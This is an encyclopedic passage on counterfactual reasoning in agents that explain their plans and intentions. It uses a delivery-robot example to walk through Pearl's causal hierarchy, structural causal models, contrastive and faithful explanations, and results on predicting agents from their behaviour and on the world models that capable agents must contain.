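# Counterfactual reasoning in agents that explain their plans and intentions

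## Background: causes, counterfactuals, plans and intentions

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Someone who says "I would have caught the train if I had left ten minutes earlier" imagines the same train, traffic and distance, and changes only the time of leaving. Philosophers have discussed such statements since David Hume in the eighteenth century. Since the 1990s computer scientists have also worked out how a program can evaluate them.

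In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that makes its own decisions in order to reach a goal, such as a program that draws up a hospital's nursing rota or a robot that carries parcels. People who depend on an agent to act for them want to know why it chose one plan over another, what it was trying to achieve, and what it will do next. A record of its past behaviour may answer some of these questions, but it cannot show what would have happened if the robot had taken a different route.

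### Plans, policies and intentions

A *plan* is a course of action that an agent chooses to reach a goal. A delivery robot's plan might be to leave the depot, follow the corridor and hand over the parcel. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, including those that never arise. If a trolley blocks the corridor, a robot with a policy has an action ready, while a robot with only a plan does not. Other researchers use "policy" to mean a norm. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026), for example, a policy is a rule such as the duty of a self-driving car to stop at an intersection while pedestrians are crossing.

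An *intended effect* is an outcome that was among the agent's reasons for acting. If a robot takes a corridor in order to deliver a parcel, and its planner merely predicts that several people will have to step aside, the delivery is an intended effect and the inconvenience is a side effect. Observing the two outcomes would not distinguish them, because they differ in the role each played in the robot's choice. Formal definitions of intention try to capture that role in terms of what the agent would have done had the outcome been different.

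A *future intention* is a course of action that the agent has settled on for later, together with the conditions under which the agent would change it. "The robot will take the lift at three o'clock" gives the action but not the conditions. The recipient also needs to know whether the robot will still take the lift if there is a queue, or if the parcel turns out to be urgent. Someone who had watched the robot for a month could predict the three o'clock trip without knowing these conditions.

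### One question, three correct answers

The following example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A delivery robot carries parcels between two wings of a building. The corridor takes 4 minutes when it is clear and 10 when it is blocked. The chance of a blockage is 0.3 at any hour, so the corridor averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 minutes. The lift takes 6 minutes off-peak and 10 in the rush hour. Rush hour makes up a quarter of the time, so the lift averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 minutes.

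Staff used to choose the route, and they sent the robot by lift only during rush hour. Now the robot chooses its own route. Today, outside rush hour, it took the corridor, met a blockage and arrived after 10 minutes. The person waiting for the parcel asks how long the lift takes.

The question can be read in three ways, each with a different correct answer. In the logs, every lift trip took 10 minutes. If the robot took the lift at a random time, the trip would take 7 minutes on average. For today's trip, at today's hour, the answer is 6 minutes.

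In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) divides questions about causes into three levels, which he labels association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *The Book of Why*, written for general readers, Pearl and Mackenzie describe the same levels as seeing, doing and imagining, and picture them as the rungs of a ladder.

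*Association* is a statistical regularity in what someone has observed. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one sees x. The 10 minutes in the logs are an association, and for some purposes that is all one needs. When staff routed the robot, a recipient who saw it enter the lift should have expected it after 10 minutes, because its presence there was a sign of rush hour. She did not need to know why taking the lift and arriving after 10 minutes went together.

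An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody makes x happen. If a manager orders the robot into the lift at a random time of day, the order carries no information about the hour, and the expected time is 7 minutes.

Confusing these two levels can be expensive. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, imagine a drugstore that hands its pricing to a learning program named Charlie. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste show no correlation with sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste and other products have fallen. The records showed no correlation because the previous manager had changed prices only when competitors changed theirs, which gave customers no reason to go elsewhere. Charlie's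 inference fails in the same way as using logs of only rush-hour lift trips to predict that a trip ordered at a random time will take 10 minutes. In both cases, the old decision-maker's habits shaped the data, and the new decision breaks with those habits.

Another thousand days of staff routing would not help, because they would add more 10-minute lift trips and no off-peak ones. Had staff occasionally used the lift off-peak, an analyst could have averaged the lift time within each kind of hour and weighted the results by how common each kind is, which would give 7 minutes. In symbols, with z for the hour, this is the sum over z of P(y | x, z)P(z). Pearl sets out the same adjustment for estimating a drug's effect from non-experimental data, where z is the patients' gender, which affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. But the analyst would first have to know that the hour was the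 only thing affecting both the staff's choice and the length of the trip, which is a belief about causes that she cannot infer from the averages.

A *counterfactual* concerns one case that has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was in fact y′. We reserve the word *hypothetical* for what would happen in a possible future or a typical case, where there is no actual outcome to condition on. The manager's 7 minutes are hypothetical, and the 6 minutes for today's trip are counterfactual.

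| Level | Question about the robot | By lift | By corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How long did logged trips by this route take? | 10 min | 5.8 min |
| Intervention | How long does a trip take if someone orders this route at a random time? | 7 min | 5.8 min |
| Counterfactual | How long would today's trip have taken by this route? | 6 min | 10 min (as it did) |

Association and intervention can give the same figure, as they do in the corridor column. Corridor blockages are equally common at all hours, so it makes no difference that staff used the corridor only off-peak. Someone with only the logs could not tell that the corridor figure, unlike the lift figure, is safe to act on.

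According to Pearl, a model that can answer questions at the counterfactual level can also answer questions at the levels of intervention and association, but the reverse does not hold. For example, controlled experiments alone cannot show how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Pearl and Mackenzie add that the difference between the levels can be proved mathematically.

### Structural causal models

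Getting the other two answers from the logs requires a description of which variables determine which others. Pearl uses a *structural causal model* for this, a set of equations that gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and background factors. The model takes the background factors as given, and observers often cannot see them.

Unlike the equations of school algebra, these equations specify which quantity determines which. Pearl (2012), in his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, illustrates this with a spring whose length Y is twice the weight X that hangs on it. The weight is 1 kilogram, so the equations are Y = 2X and X = 1, and Y = 2. The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 have the same solution. To find what the length would have been with a weight of 3 kilograms, one replaces the equation for X with X = 3. The first pair then gives Y = 6,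 which is right, and the second gives Y = 4, which is wrong for this spring. A single measurement fits both pairs, but they differ in the direction of determination, which the ordinary equals sign does not express. Pearl compares the sign in a structural equation to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left.

The delivery robot, in the days of staff routing, needs four such lines:

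- Hour = rush with probability 0.25, otherwise off-peak.
- Corridor = blocked with probability 0.3, otherwise clear.
- Route = lift if Hour is rush, otherwise corridor.
- Time = 4 by a clear corridor, 10 by a blocked one, 6 by lift off-peak, 10 by lift in the rush hour.

The hour and the state of the corridor are the background factors. The intervention do(Route = lift) replaces the third line with "Route = lift" and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of rush hour is still 0.25, and the expected time is 7. By contrast, looking up lift trips in the logs keeps the third line and selects the occasions when it produced "lift", all of which fall in the rush hour.

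The third line is also the only one that describes the decision-maker rather than the building. When the robot took over from the staff, this line changed to something like "take the route with the shorter expected time". Asking why the robot went one way is largely asking what this line now contains.

### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

With the equations in hand, the counterfactual for today's trip takes three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction.

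1. Infer the background factors from what happened. The clock shows an off-peak hour. The corridor trip lasted 10 minutes, and a clear corridor takes 4, so the corridor was blocked.
2. Change one thing. Replace the route line with "Route = lift".
3. Recompute. With the hour still off-peak, the fourth line gives 6 minutes.

The robot therefore lost 4 minutes today by taking the corridor. The corridor was still the better choice, because at an off-peak hour the robot could expect to take 5.8 minutes by corridor and 6 by lift, and it could not have known about the blockage before it set out. "The corridor was the right decision" and "the lift would have been quicker" are both true. The first compares two hypotheticals at the moment of choice, and the second compares what happened with a counterfactual. An agent that can work out only one of them will mislead somebody, either by defending a bad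 result as though nothing had gone wrong or by apologising for a sound decision.

In this example, the inference in step 1 about the blockage does not affect the lift time, and a dispatcher planning an off-peak lift trip in advance would also have predicted 6 minutes. The step matters more for other questions, such as how long today's trip would have taken if a manager had ordered the robot to use the corridor. A random trip under such an order averages 5.8 minutes, but today's would have taken 10, because the order would have changed nothing and the blockage would still have been there. Pearl's lecture mentions a formal rule that forcing something that would have occurred anyway leaves the world as it was.

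His standard example depends entirely on the first step. A pavement can get wet from rain or from a sprinkler, and the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry season. You see the sprinkler on and the pavement wet, and ask whether the pavement would be wet if the sprinkler were off. It probably would not be, because the running sprinkler is evidence of the dry season, when it is unlikely to have rained. If you skipped this inference and imagined an average day with the sprinkler off, you would also have to allow for rain in the wet season.

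In real cases, what happened usually only narrows the background factors to a range of possibilities, so the answer to a counterfactual question is a probability. The equations may also be wrong. Pearl's 2019 article includes an example with three variables in which the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumed causal structure, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. A counterfactual from a structural model is only as good as the model's equations, which the person who receives the explanation rarely sees.

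### The unstated "rather than"

The questions so far have named both routes, but ordinary why-questions usually name only one. "Why did you take the corridor?" may mean "rather than the lift", in which case the answer concerns travel times. It may also mean "rather than waiting until the afternoon", in which case the answer is that the recipient needed the parcel this morning. A member of staff who has just had to jump aside may mean "rather than going around me". The alternative the questioner has in mind is the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* is an answer that states what made the difference between the chosen action and the foil.

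The psychologist Denis Hilton made this point in 1990, in a passage that Merhout and Inclezan quote: "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it." They take their wider account of explanation from a 2019 survey by Tim Miller, who gathered social science research on how people explain things and applied it to artificial intelligence. In Miller's account, an explanation is partly a conversation, and it should be true, relevant, clear and no longer than necessary. An event has many causes, and a full list for one corridor trip would include the robot's battery and the architect of the building. The foil helps keep the explanation short and relevant by limiting that list to what would have differed between the two courses of action.

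Merhout and Inclezan find the difference by supposing that the foil had happened and looking for what would have gone wrong. If a vehicle took road A and the journey would have been longer on another road, it took road A to save time. They call the imagined case counterfactual, as much of the literature on explanation does, but it need not be counterfactual in Pearl's sense. With the delivery robot, the distinction determines whether the answer makes sense. Today the corridor took 10 minutes and the lift would have taken 6. This doesn't answer "why the corridor rather than the lift?", because it gives a reason for taking the lift. The robot chose the corridor because the figures available at the time were 5.8 minutes for the corridor and 6 for the lift. Today's counterfactual answers a different question, whether the choice turned out well.

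An explanation can state something true without giving the reason for the decision. Suppose the robot's programmers had barred it from the lift because of an unreliable door sensor. "The corridor is faster on average" would still be true, and the recipient would probably accept it, but it would not be why the robot took the corridor. A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing.

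### Pearl's claim about machines that explain themselves

Pearl has long argued that machines need causal models to converse about what they did and what they should have done. In their 2018 essay, Pearl and Mackenzie place the learning systems of the day at the level of association, except in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. They hold that machines must reach the counterfactual level before they can assess and communicate about responsibility, credit and blame. Their example is a self-driving car that honks at a drunken pedestrian. If the car had a model in which drink impairs judgement and impaired judgement leads to erratic movement, it could predict that this pedestrian will react unusually to the horn, and people could ask it afterwards why it honked. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl said that robots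 without our intuition about cause and effect could not say "I should have done better".

Pearl has since withdrawn part of the argument. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview in the magazine of the American Statistical Association, he describes testing ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two soldiers fire. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. After some digressions and further prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that he would not, because the second soldier would still have received the signal and fired. Pearl concluded that his restrictions no longer hold when the training data are text, since text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals that people have already worked out and written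 down.

He still told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need to be prompted from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. This was his impression from conversations with the systems of early 2023, and it is weak evidence about any later model. He put reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, at "level one and three-fourths". Such a program has data on interventions, but it cannot infer from two moves it has tried what a third would do, or work out the combined effect of two actions from their separate effects.

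The concession applies only partly to the robot. The firing squad example is about other people, and the rules that determine its answer were in either the prompt or a published book. To explain its own trip, a robot needs causal knowledge of both the building and its own choice. Knowledge of the building could come from text, from experiments or from an engineer who writes down the equations. But general reading about corridors and lifts does not tell the robot which of its inputs and goals led it to the corridor, or what would have sent it to the lift. Pearl's amended claim can therefore still be tested by asking whether an agent can answer such questions reliably without an explicit causal model, and whether its answers about itself are faithful.

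## Deciding whether statistical association is enough for the question asked

Whether an agent needs a causal model to explain itself depends on what people ask it. A receptionist who wants to know when the delivery robot usually arrives can find the answer in records of last month's trips, and a model of lifts and corridors would add nothing. If she asks when it would arrive with the corridor closed for painting, those records may not help.

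The table below lists five common questions and the least information needed to answer each. The robot in the right-hand column takes whichever route has the shorter expected time. With the figures used so far, it always takes the corridor, because the corridor's 5.8 minutes is less than the lift's 6 minutes off-peak and 10 minutes in the rush hour.

| Question to the agent | Least information needed | Answer for the robot |
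|---|---|---|
| What do you usually do? | Association: a record of past behaviour | It takes the corridor. |
| What would you do if...? | Intervention on the agent's circumstances: its decision rule, or a trial under the new circumstances | Off-peak, it would take the lift if blockages affected more than one corridor trip in three. |
| Why this rather than that? | Intervention: what the agent expected from each option, together with the options open to it and its preferences | It expected 5.8 minutes by corridor and 6 by lift, and it prefers short trips. |
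| What are you trying to achieve? | Intervention on the expected outcome: whether the agent would still act if the action no longer led there | To deliver the parcel. It would not enter the corridor if the recipient were elsewhere. |
| Would the other way have worked? | Counterfactual: a model of the world, with the circumstances of that occasion kept | Yes. Today the lift would have taken 6 minutes instead of 10. |

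The figure of one in three comes from the robot's decision rule. If the chance of a blockage is p, the corridor takes 4 + 6p minutes on average, which exceeds the lift's 6 minutes once p is above one third. In this building p is 0.3, so the robot has never had reason to switch, and a year of its logs would contain only corridor trips. An observer could predict tomorrow's route perfectly without knowing that a small rise in blockages would change it.

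Statistical association is enough to answer some questions of the form "what would you do if". For example, the logs can show what the robot would do if the corridor were crowded, provided they include crowded days and nothing else about those days affected the robot's choice.

Someone making a choice can only compare what each option would lead to, because none of it has happened yet. For this reason, Shachter and Heckerman's *Why did they do that?* places the causal reasoning behind a decision at the level of intervention. It reserves the counterfactual level for when people ask, after a bad outcome, what would have happened had they chosen differently. Readers who know Pearl's hierarchy may object to the third row, because *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) lists "why?" under counterfactuals. But its example, "Was it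 the aspirin that stopped my headache?", concerns the cause of something that has already happened.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an agent can almost never work out the answers at one level of the causal hierarchy from data at the level below, however much data it has. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* concerns the three levels of probabilities that any structural causal model fixes: those an agent could learn by watching, those it could learn by intervening, and the counterfactual ones. For almost every model, another model agrees with it on everything at one level but disagrees on something at the level above, so the agent cannot tell from lower-level data which model is correct.

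An invented drug example illustrates the difference between association, intervention and counterfactuals. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop a certain symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with the symptom. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one received it. Of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2% would have survived if they had taken it.

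If a researcher recorded only treatment and survival, a model in which no third factor affects both would fit her data as well as a model in which one does. In the first model, the drug saves lives. Data from more patients would not help her choose between the models, because both predict the same data.

Here, "almost" means that exceptions exist but have *measure zero*. They require exact coincidences, so if one drew a model's probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing on one exact point.

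*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), by two of the chapter's co-authors, sharpens this result. It shows that, without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of every intervention. The effects of interventions, in turn, generally don't determine the answers to every counterfactual question, but there are exceptions. The simplest is a fully deterministic model, in which no background factor varies. Each intervention then has exactly one result, and a list of those results answers every counterfactual question. For example, in a building where the corridor never gets blocked and the lift always takes 6 minutes, a trial ride on Tuesday also shows how long the lift would have taken on Monday.

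This exception doesn't help someone who has only logs, because she still needs the results of the interventions. She also can't confirm by experiment that the exception applies. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general can be verified statistically, even with unlimited ideal experiments. Even if a thousand lift rides each took exactly 6 minutes, one ride in ten thousand could still take longer.

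The theorem only concerns what data can establish without assumptions. Assumptions about causes can let an analyst answer questions that the data alone cannot settle, as when the analyst adjusts for the hour of the trip. Much of the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues is about doing this with a diagram of which variables affect which, even when nobody knows the full equations. The theorem also does not imply that data alone leave every question open. For instance, the logged average for the corridor was safe to act on.

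Sorting questions by level can be hard. One of the research questions in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) is how to determine the level of an arbitrary causal quantity.

### What watching an agent leaves open

The same problem arises when we observe an agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how well an observer can predict an AI in a new situation after watching it in a familiar one. They assume that the AI behaves as if guided by an internal causal model, and that it picks whichever decision is best according to this model. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the familiar environment.

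In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI's internal model could be either of two, called A and B here. Each cell below gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1, where 1 is good and 0 is bad.

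| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Outcomes at natural blood pressure, A and B | Outcomes with blood pressure fixed at 1, A | Outcomes with blood pressure fixed at 1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

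At natural blood pressure, models A and B make the same predictions for every type of patient. Treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%, so the AI favours treatment 1 whichever model it has. A complete record of treatments, blood pressures and outcomes would not be enough to distinguish the two models.

Suppose doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. Treatment 1 is better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. The AI would therefore make opposite choices under the two models, and someone who had only watched it could not know which to expect. The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is naturally 0. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is 1.

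This record is richer than most because it covers the effects of both treatments, and so contains information about interventions. However, it does not include an intervention on blood pressure. Whether experimental data are sufficient therefore depends partly on which variable the experiment changed.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative would be better under every internal model that fits the observations. They call it *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When only two decisions are possible, the two terms mean the same thing.

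Their Theorem 1 is a test for weak predictability when somebody fixes a variable such as blood pressure. In the simplest version, where the AI knows nothing about the individual patient, the observer compares two treatments. She assumes that, among patients whose natural blood pressure differs from the new value, one treatment would always fail and the other would always succeed. If the second treatment would still succeed less often overall, she can rule it out. If the test rules out no treatment, the observations are compatible with models that would lead the AI to opposite choices.

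In the example, 40 of every 100 patients naturally have blood pressure 1. Treatment 1 works for all 40, so its overall success rate is between 0.4 and 1.0, depending on how many of the other 60 it works for. Treatment 0 works for 20 of the 40, so its success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The observer cannot rule out treatment 0, because treatment 1's worst case is 0.4 below treatment 0's best case. She cannot rule out treatment 1 either, because treatment 0's worst case is 0.8 below treatment 1's best case.

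With different numbers, the observer could rule out treatment 0. Suppose 90 of 100 patients naturally had blood pressure 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 30. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 80 of the 100 cases and treatment 0 in at most 40. The reliability of a prediction from past behaviour depends heavily on how often the agent has already met the conditions in question.

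Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the AI in several environments tightens the limits. If we know only that some variable will behave differently, but not how, the AI's past behaviour does not rule anything out.

These results assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise. If she does not, her predictions get worse. For example, if the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good, the possible shortfalls grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to as much as 0.64 and 0.82. If she knows nothing about how that measure relates to the recorded outcome, she can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do in the new situation.

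Observed behaviour leaves some questions open even in the familiar environment. Under one common counterfactual definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have had the same expected value for her had she belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with an AI whose internal model rates its decisions as perfectly fair in this sense. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

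### What agents that generalise must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions across a sufficiently large set of changes to that environment. They measure the agent's performance by *regret*, the expected loss compared with the best possible decision. For almost all environments, the choices of an agent with no regret determine the causal model exactly. If the regret is small, one can still recover an approximate model, but its errors grow in proportion to the regret and it may miss weak causal links.

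The proof looks for the point where the agent's choice changes. In the medical example, suppose a random share of patients take the second drug, and doctors tell the AI how large the share is. With model A, treatment 1 is better at any share, so the AI never switches. With model B, the two treatments tie when one third of patients take the drug, and above that share the AI switches to treatment 0. Seeing its choice at a share of one half would therefore distinguish A from B. The exact switching point also gives information about the probabilities inside the model.

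Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She cannot retrain by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To assess these patients well from the start, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, and it knows what has changed. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome by altering the environment, such as classifying a patient's risk. It does not cover a delivery robot, whose route determines what it meets next, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The model they recover gives the effects of interventions, but it does not in general determine what would have happened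 on a particular occasion.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps in an environment that stays the same while their goals vary. The agent can see the full state of the environment, and its goals combine several sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another. If its failure rate is bounded on every goal with up to n sub-goals, its policy contains a *world model*, which here means the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

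To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent either-or goals and watch which option it pursues. If somebody tells a maintenance robot to repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice is evidence of which task it is more likely to complete. Observing many such choices narrows down the probabilities. If P is the true probability of a transition, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the extracted probability is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

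For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, the error in the extracted model is at most 0.22 for goals of up to 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals of up to 101. An agent that is competent at longer tasks therefore needs a more accurate model. In one randomly generated test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

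The formula gives no useful limit when n is 1, and no such limit exists for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal myopic agent. Such an agent needs no world model, so a long record of good single-step decisions does not prove that an agent represents what its actions lead to.

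Even a perfect model of this kind may lack causal information that an explanation needs. It gives the effects of the agent's own actions but does not determine how variables affect one another at a single moment. A robot's model could include exactly how often a crowded lobby and a blocked corridor occur together, and the robot could plan perfectly around both, without any information about which causes which. The robot could not then say whether clearing the lobby would clear the corridor. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

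### From having a model to reporting it

Proofs that a capable agent must contain a model of its world do not show that the agent can explain itself. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes only that a model exists in the policy. It leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan, and what the agent can be said to know. An outsider extracts the model by giving the agent many goals and recording its responses, and nothing in the theorem gives the agent itself access to the result. The delivery robot's policy might contain everything needed to work out the lift's off-peak time, but the recipient will still hear a stock phrase if the robot's speech program picks from a list of them.

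The extracted model also describes the environment, whereas a faithful explanation has to describe what produced the decision. Suppose the robot takes the corridor because it wrongly expects the lift to take 9 minutes off-peak. An explanation that cites the true figure of 6 minutes would misstate the robot's reason. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover the agent's own model, including its errors, assuming the agent acts consistently with that model. But that assumption is close to what the person asking for an explanation wants to check.

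### When an agent can do without a causal model

Association is enough for a recipient who only wants to plan her afternoon, as long as the robot, its instructions and the building stay as they were. A forecast from the logs may even be better than one from an incorrect causal model.

Another argument against insisting on explicit causal models is that agents act, and so collect causal information as they go. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention for this reason. In a similar table, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts multi-armed bandits at that level. In these problems, a program repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns from the rewards. If the delivery robot tried the lift at random times, the plain average of its lift trip times would approach 7 minutes, without anyone having to write down an equation. That is the correct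 answer for a trip that a manager orders at a random time.

The robot could learn this without choosing routes at random, as long as it recorded everything that influenced its choice and sometimes took each route in every kind of circumstance. It could then compare routes taken in similar circumstances. Staff who pick a route on a hunch leave no such record, so software agents have an advantage here, but only for actions they have tried.

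Language models present a harder case, because much of their training consists of predicting text that other people wrote. Pearl had argued that a system that only fits observed data remains at the level of association, however sophisticated its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. The learning agent took no actions during training and only learned to imitate records of the expert. In all of those records, D had no influence on E.

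The researchers then let the agent act on its own in systems where D was the main influence on E. It carried out the experiments, used the link it had never seen in training, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules based on correlations.

This was possible because the training records contained someone else's interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues write, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental results are still experimental when someone reads them in a journal. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could apply the experimental strategy to a property that had never been relevant in those examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

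The result narrows Pearl's claim but does not refute it. The agent still had to intervene when it encountered a new system, and follow-up experiments showed that observing the system was not enough. The systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues also expect that training through action generally produces more robust strategies. They tested whether agents can discover how an outside system works and use that knowledge, which is different from explaining their own choices.

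Another advantage of software, for questions about the agent's own choices, is that people can often run it again. To find out what the robot would do if the chance of a blockage were 0.4, an engineer can change that figure in a copy of the program and see which route it takes. At an off-peak hour it takes the lift, because the corridor would now average 6.4 minutes. She doesn't need a separate model of the robot's choice, because the program is the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the mechanisms can obtain any causal quantity by simulating them. In the medical example, too, doctors could find out by describing the second drug to the AI in a trial and seeing which treatment it picks.

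If the engineer also restores the original inputs, memory and random numbers, she can answer a counterfactual question about one particular decision. The program is then deterministic, so it falls under the exception that Ibeling and Icard describe.

Re-running the agent is an experiment, so the engineer doesn't need an explicit causal model, but association alone is still not enough. Re-running also reproduces only the agent, not the building as it was this morning. It can show that the robot would have taken the lift, but not how long the lift would have taken. For that the engineer needs a simulator, which is itself a causal model. She must also decide which inputs are worth changing, which is a research problem for a learned policy with thousands of inputs.

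### Alternatives and preferences

Causal information, however obtained, does not fully explain why an agent chose as it did. Shachter and Heckerman agree with Pearl that explaining a decision requires causal reasoning, but they argue that the decision-maker's alternatives and her preferences among the outcomes are equally important.

In one example, a driver on a short errand can either pay for parking or risk a fine. Paying is the better choice if the probability of detection times the fine exceeds the price of parking. If parking costs 5 and the fine is 60, the probability must be above one in twelve. Suppose two drivers both put it at one in twenty, so by this calculation neither should pay. One pays anyway because she dislikes parking without paying, and the other drives on to a free space he knows nearby. Their shared beliefs about cause and effect do not explain why either of them departed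 from the rule.

Shachter and Heckerman make the same point about Pearl's example of a person who asks, "I am about to quit my job, but should I?" They cannot see how causal analysis could settle his question without information about what else he could do and what he wants from his work. They add that the available alternatives are seldom as clean as the interventions in a causal model. A patient would like her doctor to perform do(disease = false), but the doctor can only offer treatments, with their side effects.

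This matters for contrastive explanations because the foil, the alternative the questioner asks about, may never have been available to the agent, as with the robot whose programmers had barred it from the lift.

Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour is no easier than inferring its causal beliefs. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and a world model, and their own method derives the world model from the policy and the goals. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but someone who only watches the robot has, at best, its policy. If the robot always keeps to the corridor, it may be aiming for short trips and expecting the lift to be slow, or it may be keeping the lift free for visitors, with no estimate of the lift's speed.

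## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the plan not chosen

A symbolic planner is the easiest agent to question about its plans because an engineer has written down its model of the world. The model lists the facts that can be true or false, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. The model may also specify how much time or other resources each action uses. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, if possible one that uses few resources.

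Three actions are enough to describe the delivery robot's task at an off-peak hour: take the corridor (5.8 minutes), take the lift (6 minutes) and hand over the parcel. The times are averages that leave out the uncertainty about blockages, which a planner this simple cannot represent. The planner returns the corridor plan because it takes less time.

### What causal links leave out

A plan like this already contains a simple kind of explanation. A *causal link* joins two steps when the first makes true a fact that the second requires. Taking the corridor gets the robot to the other wing, where it has to be to hand over the parcel. A program can therefore answer "why did you take the corridor?" by following the links from that action to the goal.

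The answer "to reach the other wing and hand over the parcel" is true, and it is useful if the person meant "rather than staying at the depot". If she meant "rather than taking the lift", it is useless, because the lift plan has the same links. The links show how the chosen plan works but contain nothing about the plans the robot did not choose.

Links between steps can also fail to explain their timing. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves that a robot must first set up. Tom sets up one shelf eight minutes into the plan, although Jerry does not bring the pallet until near the end. The two steps are linked because the shelf must be ready before Jerry unloads, but it would still be ready if Tom set it up eight minutes later. When the planner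 tries this, Tom is still standing at the shelf and blocks Jerry's way, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. Finding the reason for the early setup therefore requires working out what would happen if Tom did it later.

### Planning again with the user's alternative

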